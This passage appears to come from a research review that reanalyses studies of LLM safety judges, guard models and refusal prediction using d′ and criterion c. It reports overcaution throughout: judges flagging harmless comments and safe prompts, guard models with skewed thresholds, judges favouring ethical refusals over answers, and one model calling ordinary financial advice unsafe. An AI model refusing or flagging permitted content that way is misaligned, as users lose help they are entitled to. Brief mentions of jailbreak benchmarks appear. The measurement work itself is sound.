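*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested how system prompts change what 13 models refuse. The researchers wrote eight families of prompts, each prioritizing a different behavior, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts gave conditions for applying it, and the third kind added instructions for doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings per family, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests under every prompt.

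| | Effect on c (partial η²) | Effect on d′ (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Prompt clarity | .188 | .014 (not significant) |

Partial η² is the variation that a factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. Each value has its own denominator, so a column doesn't add up to 1.

Every model had a lower c when the prompts prioritized refusing (average .30) than when they prioritized answering (average .55). Clearer prompts also lowered c, from .51 to .44 to .36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. These shifts are modest. For a model with the average values, switching from the vague prompts to the clearest ones raises the refusal rate from 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% for safe ones.

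The contrast between prompt families is less sharp than it looks from the η² values. Average c differed by .25 between the refusing and answering families, but average d′ also differed by .21 between the answering family and one that told models to rely on sufficient evidence. The η² for d′ is much smaller mainly because d′, the noisier measure, had more unexplained scatter. A better reason to think that prompts mainly move the threshold is that c shifted the same way in every model, while the differences in d′ varied in direction. There are exceptions, such as the safety prompt in *XSTest*, which raised Mistral-7B's d′ and lowered its c.

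The link between clarity and c is well supported, but clarity may not be the cause. Many of the prompts that cover doubtful cases tell the model when to refuse, even in the family that prioritizes answering. Mentioning refusal might be enough to lower the threshold.

The test set also mixed two sources unevenly. All 250 safe requests came from XSTest, but 400 of the 600 unsafe ones came from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Differences in style or subject between the two collections could therefore add to d′. The researchers repeated the analysis on 28 XSTest requests that all 13 models had answered, and again found larger effects on c than on d′. The uneven mix is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, though it may still inflate the d′ values.

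To save money, the three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests under every prompt. Only eight of the 28 shared requests were unsafe, so a different answer to one of them changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest in the study, therefore deserves little weight.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, labelled the responses without seeing the requests. It sorted them into six kinds, and only outright refusals counted as "unsafe" verdicts. A response that declined part of a request and offered a safe alternative was supposed to be labelled "safe help", which counted as a non-refusal. When a person relabelled 105 responses from the commercial models, Llama and the person agreed on 69% of them, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help. Llama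 had labelled 6 of those 27 as refusals and 15 as compliance.

Counting only outright refusals can also distort d′. If a prompt leads a model to answer an unsafe request with a clarifying question instead of refusing it, the hit rate falls, even though the model may have detected the danger just as well. The prompts that encouraged clarification produced one of the lower d′ values, 2.28. The d′ in this study therefore measures how well refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, which is narrower than how well the models detect harm.

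Instructions also change the kinds of errors that model judges make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, ten models decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions matched a reference answer. Wrong acceptances made up 81% of their errors with short prompts and 52% with long, detailed prompts. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the threshold shifted. But the judges were right about 96% of the time, so these percentages are based on roughly 20 errors per judge. They also depend on how many of the answers were wrong.

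### Longer records of the work

When one model checks another's work, it often sees a record of the steps the other model says it took. *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether longer records affect the judge. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Each task had a correct recommendation and a flawed one that broke a single requirement, and the customer reviews shown always included one that exposed the flaw. The record ranged from nothing to an eight-step account that listed a double-check of the requirement the flawed recommendation broke. With three runs of each combination, the analysis covered 4,551 judgments.

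The judges rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever the record, but a confident record made them reject more of the correct ones. In the most affected model, Qwen3-next-80B, the false rejection rate rose from 58% with no record to 96% with the longest. For two Claude Opus models, the rate rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

The researchers conclude that the record moved the threshold but did not change discrimination. Their pooled figures seem to support this, but the results for the individual models do not. The d′ values below for the two individual models are calculated from the reported c and false-alarm rates.

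| | False alarms, no record → longest | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 39% → 60% | −0.94 → −1.58 | 2.42 → 2.68 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% → 96% | −1.29 → −2.05 | 2.2 → 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | −0.61 → −1.29 | 1.9 → 2.2 |

The problem is that Qwen3's hit rate was at ceiling: it rejected all 57 flawed recommendations both with no record and with the longest one. The log-linear correction turns 57/57 into 57.5/58, or .991, so z(H) is 2.38, its maximum, in both cases. Any rise in false alarms therefore lowers the estimated d′ by the full change in z(FA), and c by half of it, regardless of what changed inside the model.

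At a 96% false-alarm rate, Qwen3 would miss about one flawed recommendation in 20,000 if its true d′ stayed at 2.2 and only its threshold moved, and about one in 100 if its true d′ fell to 0.7. The test's 57 judgments are too few to distinguish these cases, and they provide less evidence than 57 independent judgments would because they come from three runs on each of 19 tasks. Catching the flaw in all 19 tasks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%.

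Gemma's d′ rose for an equally fragile reason. Gemma missed three flawed recommendations with no record and none with the longest record. The pooled d′ rose because four misses disappeared. If there had been no misses to begin with, the same false alarms would have given a pooled d′ of 3.2 without a record and 2.7 with the longest, and the record would have seemed to harm discrimination.

The experiment shows that longer records made some models reject more correct work without causing visible misses, but it can't show that d′ stayed the same. The researchers recommend a test with better-hidden errors, which would lower the hit rate and make d′ measurable. The confidence ratings the models gave with each verdict could also help, by showing whether the models were more confident when rejecting flawed work than when rejecting correct work.

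Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut Qwen3's false rejections with the longest record from 96% to 65%, and Gemma's from 58% to 30%. Without the names, about 60% of the reasons given for false rejections were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That reason disappeared once the names were added. Part of the shift in c therefore came from missing information rather than a general reluctance to approve. Even with the names, false rejections by the three open models rose as the record got longer. In about half of the remaining reasons, the judge treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

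### Explanations that make judges more lenient

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a shift in the opposite direction, in a test without a ceiling. They asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, and varied only the explanation accompanying each answer. On average, the judges rejected 42% of the 96 wrong answers and 23% of the 84 correct ones when there was no explanation, and 30% and 13% when there was a short, plausible one.

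If "wrong" is the property to be detected, these averages correspond to a c of +0.46 without an explanation and +0.84 with one, and to a d′ of only 0.5 to 0.6. d′ rose in about half of the judges and fell in the rest, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which offset most of the additional wrong answers they accepted. A user who looked only at accuracy would have missed a 13-point drop in how often the judges rejected wrong answers.

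The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. Generic text moved the judges slightly toward rejection, by 0.08, while an explanation taken from a different question moved them by 0.95. This suggests that the judges treated a relevant explanation as evidence for the answer, and did not just relax their standards whenever they saw an explanation. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications.

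This may also explain why the two studies found effects in opposite directions. The records in *Beyond Accuracy* came from templates and claimed that someone had checked each requirement, but they added no facts about the restaurant. They resemble the generic text in Cai and colleagues' test, which also made judges a little stricter. The instructions may also have contributed, since the restaurant judges were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

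### Stricter prompts and false preferences

A judge that compares two answers can also raise a false alarm by preferring one when they are equally good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) began with pairs of identical texts. The title compares a preference between identical texts to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. In an exploratory study, three models could choose either text or declare a tie, and all three declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank texts.

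The researchers also made 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same items on a five-item checklist. Llama-3.1-8B, which had passed the test with identical texts, expressed a preference every time. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the answers. The earlier test presumably missed this position bias because the model detected that the two texts were the same.

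Qwen2.5-32B did better, falsely preferring one answer in 25.8% of the comparisons between equal answers. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but it also turned correct choices into ties. When one answer met exactly one more checklist item than the other, the model chose the better answer in 50% of comparisons, down from 94% before the change.

This looks like a higher threshold for declaring a preference, but Usami and colleagues withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that it is purely a threshold shift. A strict prompt could also make the model worse at comparing answers, with or without raising the threshold. An experimenter could separate these effects by plotting how often the model picks the better answer as the quality gap grows. A pure threshold shift would slide the curve toward larger gaps, while a loss of discrimination would flatten it. Usami and colleagues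 tried the strict prompt on only one model, with pairs that differed by zero, one or five items, which is too few gap sizes to fit the curve. They also didn't randomize the order of testing. Finding no significant change in the slope would not be enough to show that discrimination stayed the same, because a small study can easily miss a change. The researchers would first have to set the largest change they would treat as negligible, and then show that the true change was smaller.

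A false-preference rate of zero is also a floor, which causes the same problem as a ceiling on hits. If we treat any preference as the verdict "one answer is better", the neutral prompt gives a d′ of about 2.2. Under the strict prompt, z(H) is 0, so d′ depends entirely on a false-alarm rate too low to measure. A true rate of 2% would make d′ about 2.1, and a rate of 0.1% would make it 3.1. Discrimination may therefore have fallen slightly, stayed the same or improved.

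The main study tested two models on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Neither model expressed a preference between identical answers under either prompt. Each model also compared a preferred answer with a rejected one for every question, in both orders, which gave 204 comparisons per model under each prompt.

| Model and prompt | Preferred answer chosen | Tie | Rejected answer chosen |
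|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

A higher threshold turns some choices into ties, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2.5 followed this pattern, but Qwen3.6 chose the rejected answer five more times under the strict prompt. A higher threshold alone can't explain that increase because it can't produce new wrong choices, but five is few enough to be chance. One response from Qwen2.5 under the strict prompt was invalid.

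A simple threshold shift doesn't explain Qwen2.5's results either. Nearly all its losses came from one presentation order, in which its rate of choosing the preferred answer fell from 87% to 46%. In the other order, the rate fell only from 78% to 72%. The strict prompt may have interacted with a position bias, though the researchers can't rule out changes in the serving software or effects of the order in which the tests were run.

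### What moves discrimination

The largest differences in d′ in these experiments are between models. In the system-prompt study, average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten fully tested models, a far larger difference than any change of prompt produced. The threshold also differs between models, so replacing a judge with a more discriminating one may also change how readily it flags texts.

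Discrimination depends partly on model size. On Dong and colleagues' household-tool questions, the slope that measures discrimination rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter one, but in the newer Qwen3.5 family it peaked at 9 billion. Dong and colleagues' steering mainly changed the threshold, whereas raising the temperature in Cacioli's trivia experiments changed both the threshold and discrimination.

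Training can raise or lower d′, even on the same task. In *Represented but misread*, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 when models judged whether German texts were AI-written. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where it judged human messages more likely to be AI-written than AI messages. The cues it had learned to associate with AI writing in news were apparently associated with human writing in chats.

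Even when every label in the added data is correct, as in this experiment, a model can learn to detect a property in one kind of text and become worse at detecting it in another. Safety training could likewise affect a judge's discrimination differently across topics, even if it improves average performance, though this experiment involved neither safety training nor sensitive subjects.

### Predicting refusals on ten topics

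Of these experiments, the one in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes closest to comparing sensitive topics. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics, including weapons, drugs, hacking, fraud and hate speech, and ranged from safe to clearly harmful. Each request appeared in three wordings. A hit was a refusal that the model had predicted, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal that didn't happen.

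| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama predicted far too many refusals, so it had the lowest accuracy even though its d′ was higher than that of two other models. The exact values of its d′ (3.29) and c (−0.86) are doubtful, though, because they imply a false-alarm rate of 22%, whereas Llama wrongly predicted refusal for about 31% of the requests it nearly always answered.

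d′ was lower within groups of similar requests. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.78 on requests that the model refused at most 20% of the time and 0.51 on those it refused 20–40% of the time. Gondil concludes that models know less about their own behaviour near the boundary. That may be true, but sorting requests by how often the model refused them also removes most of the easy contrasts between harmless and clearly harmful ones. The overall d′ benefits from those contrasts.

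Accuracy varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was 14.4% on weapons and 1.1% on hate speech. Gondil describes weapons as the hardest topic for all four models, with accuracies between 85.6% and 91.9%, but that can't be right for two of them. GPT-5.2 scored 82.2% on hate speech and Llama averaged 80% over all topics, both below the range for weapons. Gondil suggests that weapons are difficult because legitimate questions about history or chemistry overlap with dangerous ones.

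The topic results give only accuracy, which can't separate d′ from c. If a model refuses half of the requests on a topic, an accuracy of 86% could mean a d′ of about 2.2 with no bias, or a d′ of 3.5 with a c of about −1.2 or +1.2. Accuracy also depends on the share of requests that a model refuses, which varies by topic.

Even if d′ were calculated separately for each topic, it would measure how well a model predicts its own refusals, which is different from how well a judge discriminates. A model that refused every question about weapons and answered every question about fraud could predict its refusals perfectly by reading only the topic. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Excluding partial refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points.

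### The combination that none of them tested

The experiments on system prompts, records and strict instructions show that the surrounding text can considerably change how readily a model flags the same items. Gondil's results show that models with similar d′ can have very different thresholds. The evidence that d′ stays constant when the threshold moves is strongest for prompt clarity and weak where the hit rate reached 100% or the false alarm rate reached zero.

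None of these four studies varies the sensitivity of the topic while models judge a property unrelated to safety. Gondil and the system-prompt study use sensitive requests, but the "present" verdict is a refusal or a prediction of one, so a tendency to avoid the topic is hard to separate from the judgment itself. The restaurant study tests a property unrelated to safety but includes no sensitive topics. In Usami and colleagues' main study, 17 of the 102 questions came from a safety category, where the preferred answer may just be the safer one. An experiment to fill this gap could have models judge a property such as the presence of factual errors in matched passages about explosives and about photosynthesis, and report d′ and c for each topic.

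## What has been found about safety-trained judges and sensitive topics?

Sensitive topics change some judges' verdicts, but published tests rarely show whether the judges also discriminate less well on those topics. Many tests report only false alarms or only hits, and nearly all measure judgments of harmfulness, which is hard to separate from the topic. As of early December 2026, no published study of judges appears to vary topic sensitivity independently of a property unrelated to safety, such as factual error.

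### A political frame around harmless comments

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the apparent topic of a text without changing the text itself. They took 5,000 news-website comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic and put a short introduction before each one. The neutral introduction attributed the comment to an unnamed speaker in a discussion of an unnamed topic, and the others named both. Three models then rated each comment's toxicity, and the researchers counted a high rating as a flag.

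| Subject and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The largest rise in false alarms was about 1.2 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 with the Republican introduction. The rise looks small because most of the comments were far from the threshold. In z-scores it is a shift of 0.31, which would raise the flag rate for borderline comments from 50% to 62%.

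Every comment was harmless, so the experiment gives no hit rate and d′ can't be computed. Suppose GPT-3.5 caught 60% of toxic comments with the neutral introduction, for a d′ of 2.6. If it caught 71% with the Republican introduction, d′ would be the same and only the threshold would have moved. If it still caught 60%, d′ would have fallen to 2.3.

The introductions also varied more than just the topic. For GPT-3.5, switching the speaker from a Democrat to a Republican made a bigger difference than switching from the neutral introduction to the Democrat one, although both party versions are about politics. An introduction can also change what a comment means: "Can you read?" might be sincere in one setting and an insult in a political argument. The human raters labelled the comments without the introductions, so some of the extra flags may have been correct.

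Offensive words and the choice of cut-off mattered far more than the political frame. In a separate test with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o flagged 49% of harmless comments that contained offensive words and 5.6% of those that didn't. When it gave ratings on a five-point scale instead, raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 reduced false alarms on comments without offensive words from 15.2% to 0.9%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are for an older generation of judges.

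Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, used a crossed design on a much larger scale. They combined names for 125 groups, including slurs, with positive and negative statements to make over 1.3 million sentences. They then compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity. Some systems flagged slurs even in positive sentences.

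The sentences include both praise and abuse, so this design can yield a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each group, but Fasching and Lelkes mainly compare systems. They found that different systems gave identical sentences very different scores, especially for certain groups, and they attribute this to where each system draws the boundary around harmful content. Different thresholds would produce such differences, but so would a system that is worse at telling praise from abuse. Flagging a slur in a friendly sentence also may not be a false alarm, since some moderation rules forbid slurs in any context.

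### Harmless replies to harmful requests

A judge of chatbot replies usually sees the user's request as well, and it may react to the request when it should be judging the reply. A blank reply tests for this because it can't contain any harm, so a verdict of "unsafe" can only come from the request. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that guards can call a blank reply unsafe when the request was unsafe.

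Blank replies are harmless, so they can reveal a guard's false alarms but not its hits. A guard that flags them may still give harmful replies higher scores. In that case, it can discriminate, but its threshold is too low. A guard trained mostly on complete exchanges would also rarely have seen an unsafe request followed by a blank reply, so it may never have had to judge the reply separately from the request.

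*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a slightly fuller kind of harmless reply, one that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops. One judge was explicitly prompted to treat these replies as harmless, but it still gave them an average harm score of .961 on a scale from 0 to 1. The topic of the request may have raised the score, but so may the agreeable opening, which usually comes before real compliance. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing the empty promise with a blank reply to the same request. If the judge flags the promise much more often, it is reacting to the wording of the reply and not only to the topic.

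Another result from the same study looks more like a failure of discrimination. Under one judge prompt, truly harmful replies produced by an attack method called GPTFuzzer received a lower average score than replies that were irrelevant or only repeated the request. A judge whose only problem was a low threshold would still have scored the harmful replies highest. When a different prompt told the judge to ignore disclaimers and warnings, the harmful replies scored higher. The judge therefore had the information it needed to rank the replies correctly, but the disclaimers had probably outweighed it.

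### Twenty judges of companion chatbots

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 judges on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. A human annotator labelled 465 conversations as harmless and sorted the other 1,658 into eight kinds of harm. The judges' false-alarm rates ranged from 3% for a small Qwen3 model to 90% for Mistral-medium-3.

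The study reports how often each judge chose the right label out of nine, not its hit rate, and a judge that detects harm but names the wrong kind is counted as wrong. We can still calculate a minimum hit rate. GPT-4o had a false-alarm rate of 25%, so it correctly cleared about 349 harmless conversations. Given its overall accuracy of about 85%, it also labeled roughly 1,456 harmful conversations correctly, so its hit rate was at least 88%. Its d′ was therefore at least 1.8, and its c was −0.25 or lower, which indicates a bias toward answering "harmful".

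For the small Qwen3 model, the limits are too wide to be useful. Its accuracy is 53%, but its hit rate could be anywhere from 41% to nearly 100%, so its d′ could be 1.6 or it could be more than 4.

Mistral-medium-3 is more informative, even though it flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. Its precision for "no harm", the share of its "no harm" verdicts that were correct, was 100%, so it cleared the other 48 harmless conversations and no harmful ones. With the log-linear correction, this gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −2.3. The d′ depends heavily on the correction because there were no misses. But a judge that couldn't discriminate would almost certainly have cleared some harmful conversations too, so an extremely low threshold for flagging harm explains its false alarms better.

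Ren and colleagues also report that 16 of the 20 judges had a precision below 80% for "no harm". This means that over a fifth of the conversations these judges cleared were harmful, which is a sign of misses rather than of frequent false alarms, as they interpret it. Seven judges had false-alarm rates below 20%, and at least three of them must be among the 16, so some judges with few false alarms still let through a fair number of harmful conversations.

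This matters for the effect of reasoning before the verdict, which varied between models.

| Judge | False alarms without reasoning | False alarms with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 15% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6% | 8% |

With reasoning, Qwen3-30B correctly labelled about 265 more harmless conversations "no harm", which by itself would raise its accuracy by 12 points. Yet Ren and colleagues found that reasoning versions were not consistently more accurate. If Qwen3-30B's accuracy stayed about the same, it must also have mislabelled about 265 more harmful conversations. If it labelled most of those "no harm", reasoning mainly raised its threshold for reporting harm. If it instead assigned them the wrong kind of harm, d′ improved. The published figures don't show which happened.

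They also do not give false alarms by topic. About 48% of all the conversations fall under sexual behaviour, and the judges' instructions count sexual conversations as harmful even when the user enjoys them. A judge could catch about 61% of the harmful conversations just by recognising sexual content. Responding to the topic is therefore often the correct way to apply the rule in this set.

The researchers' selection of conversations also inflates the false-alarm rates. They kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged, so most of those models had flagged even the harmless ones. The same six models are among the 20 judges, but their reported false-alarm rates add up to an average of only 2.7 flags per harmless conversation, below the required four. The prompt asked for both a safe-or-unsafe label and a kind of harm, and one possible explanation is that the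 researchers used the label for screening and the kind of harm for scoring. If so, a judge's measured threshold depends on which of its two answers the researchers use.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured hits and false alarms on seven public benchmarks, using about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each. One of these, XSTest, contains both safe prompts that sound dangerous and their unsafe counterparts. Röttger and colleagues had used XSTest to count refusals, but Hu asked models to judge the prompts, so the results below are based on verdicts. The d′ and c values include the log-linear correction.

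| Judge | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 84% | 2.30 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 3.38 | −0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 100% | 2.99 | −1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 100% | 2.93 | −1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 100% | 0.76 | −2.20 |

Hu's test on a sample of XSTest comes closest to a within-topic test of judges, because the safe and unsafe prompts share much of their vocabulary. Some prompts may have lost their counterparts in the sampling. Four of the five judges distinguished safe from unsafe prompts well, but three of those four also flagged between a fifth and about a third of the safe prompts. This pattern fits a low threshold for flagging much better than verdicts based on alarming words alone.

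Llama-3.1-8B could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, although it seemed to be the one judge that flagged whatever sounded dangerous. The original prompt hid this ability by pushing nearly every answer to the same side. It used (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama flagged 33% of the safe prompts and 97% of the unsafe ones. When Hu reworded the instructions but kept the letters, it flagged 49% and 99%. In both cases d′ was at least 2.2.

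On WildGuard, a benchmark that includes prompts written to get around safety measures, swapping the letters lowered Llama's false alarms from 68% to 36% but raised its hits from 79% to 88%. A preference for the letter A alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The low thresholds on XSTest can be compared with those on the other six benchmarks, but c is easy to misread. Easier harmful items move the midpoint from which c is measured, so c falls even if the threshold stays the same relative to the harmless items. Qwen2.5-7B had a c of −0.89 on XSTest and +0.28 on WildGuard, a difference of 1.17. Its false-alarm rates were 21% and 12%, which differ by only 0.36 in z-scores. The remaining 0.81 arises because the unsafe XSTest prompts were easier to recognise. When harmful items differ in difficulty between topics, comparisons should also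 include false-alarm rates.

Hu's results also include hit rates, which are missing for the companion-chatbot judges. One of the models was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, its false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, and its hit rate was 79%, compared with 92%. These averages give a d′ of 1.79 for the reasoning version and 0.40 for the ordinary one, and a c of +0.08 and −1.23 respectively, so both discrimination and the threshold seem to have changed. However, the answer format makes the ordinary version's d′ artificially low, so reasoning may have improved discrimination by less than the difference in d′. The reasoning training could also have changed much else about the model, including the effects of its safety training.

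The models in the table are small, and newer ones have replaced most of them. Hu groups the results by benchmark, and a benchmark such as XSTest covers many subjects. But Hu has also released every model's verdict and confidence on every item, so others could sort the items by topic and draw an ROC curve for each.

### Guard models that miss most harmful texts

Several models built specifically for safety are biased toward not flagging items, which suggests that safety training does not make all judges over-sensitive. In Hu's comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless items and missed 35% of harmful ones (c = +0.63), while ShieldGemma flagged 4% and missed 50% (c = +0.89). WildGuard (a model with the same name as the benchmark) and Aegis were almost neutral.

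Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found the same bias on 79,331 texts. They rank 14 guards by hit rate because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the hit rates and precision they report.

| Guard model | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 1.09 | −0.45 |
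| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 1.24 | −0.13 |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 1.07 | +0.65 |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% | 0.79 | +0.83 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 0.78 | +1.07 |

For the last three models, the study's confusion matrices imply false-alarm rates more than twice as high as those implied by its reported hit rates, precision and accuracy. The reported figures are probably more reliable because they agree with one another.

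Qwen Guard has the highest hit rate, mostly because of its threshold. It has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the hit rate to 47% and the false-alarm rate to 7%, and moves the model from first place to tenth. The two ways of counting give two points on the model's ROC curve, and a straight line through them on the z-ROC has a slope of about 0.78. At a false-alarm rate of 11%, this line predicts a hit rate of 55% for Qwen Guard, compared with Llama Guard's 33%. Llama Guard therefore has a higher threshold and discriminates less well on these texts.

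Hit rates varied widely by topic. Llama Guard caught 81% of harmful texts about violence and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 12% of those with profanity. This could mean that it discriminates better on violence, or that it flags almost any text about violence. The study can't show which is true because its harmless texts aren't sorted by topic. They all come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments scored automatically for toxicity. The guards' rules also differ. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses are texts it was never meant to flag.

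Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies on keywords, because it does well on "explicit" categories and badly on "implicit" ones. But their implicit group includes profanity, which is about the easiest category to find by keyword. A simpler explanation for that result would be that Llama Guard's policy doesn't treat swearing as a safety violation.

### Agreement on violence, disagreement on advice

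*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on two groups of exchanges. The first covered violence and other obvious harms, and the second covered advice in regulated fields such as finance, along with automated decisions such as hiring. For English replies about violence, the judges agreed on safety in 92% of comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the advice group, they agreed in 74% of comparisons, with an alpha of −.04.

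The judges' agreement on violence, the most sensitive topic, does not show that they judged it most accurately. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so hits and false alarms cannot be counted. Six judges that flagged every text about violence would agree perfectly, even if many of those flags were wrong. The replies about violence were also easier to judge, because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the replies, mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, while it answered the requests for advice.

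Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice replies unsafe, while the other judges mostly accepted them. Haiku explained that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. It objected to the kind of advice rather than to a mistake in it, as one would expect if the topic drove its verdict. But the judges were asked only whether each reply was safe, and someone could reasonably consider any personal financial advice from a chatbot unsafe. Testing whether Haiku could still tell good advice from bad would require replies with known errors and a question about those errors.

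The judge that flagged most readily did so on credit scores, visas and job applications, so the topics that are sensitive for a judge may also include ones beyond the usual examples of violence and weapons.

### Judges that approve of refusals

A judge with an aversion to a topic might also favour replies that avoid it. Pasch (2025) examined this in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, using 49,938 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. A trained classifier identified ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

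People chose an ethical refusal 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. Part of this gap arises because people declared far more ties, which the table leaves out.

| Share of decided comparisons that the refusal won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

When Pasch also controlled for the length of the replies, their similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing reply, the difference between people and judges remained large for ethical refusals and was small for technical ones. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. A general preference for refusals would have appeared in both types, so the judges seem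 to respond to the ethical reason or to the requests that prompt it.

Pasch calls this a moderation bias but does not say whether the users or the judges are right. Each user had written the request and presumably wanted an answer, even if the request was harmful, so a judge that preferred a refusal to instructions for a crime could disagree with the user and still be correct. To count hits and false alarms, a third party would have to decide which refusals were justified. A judge that favoured justified and unjustified refusals alike would be responding to the topic, while one that favoured mainly justified refusals would be detecting harm that the users had disregarded.

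Both judges are from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse. The finding matters most when a judge's preferences are used as a training reward.

### Answers behind a refusal

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it well. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) investigated this by asking 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Their main test used 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When a model refused, they took the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers at the start of its reply and compared the average with real survey responses.

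On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the hidden answers behind refusals scored .718 and the answers models gave without refusing scored .690. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that safety training blocks an answer the model has already formed. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 safety-trained models. The gap is small, equal to less than a tenth of a point on a 1-to-4 survey scale.

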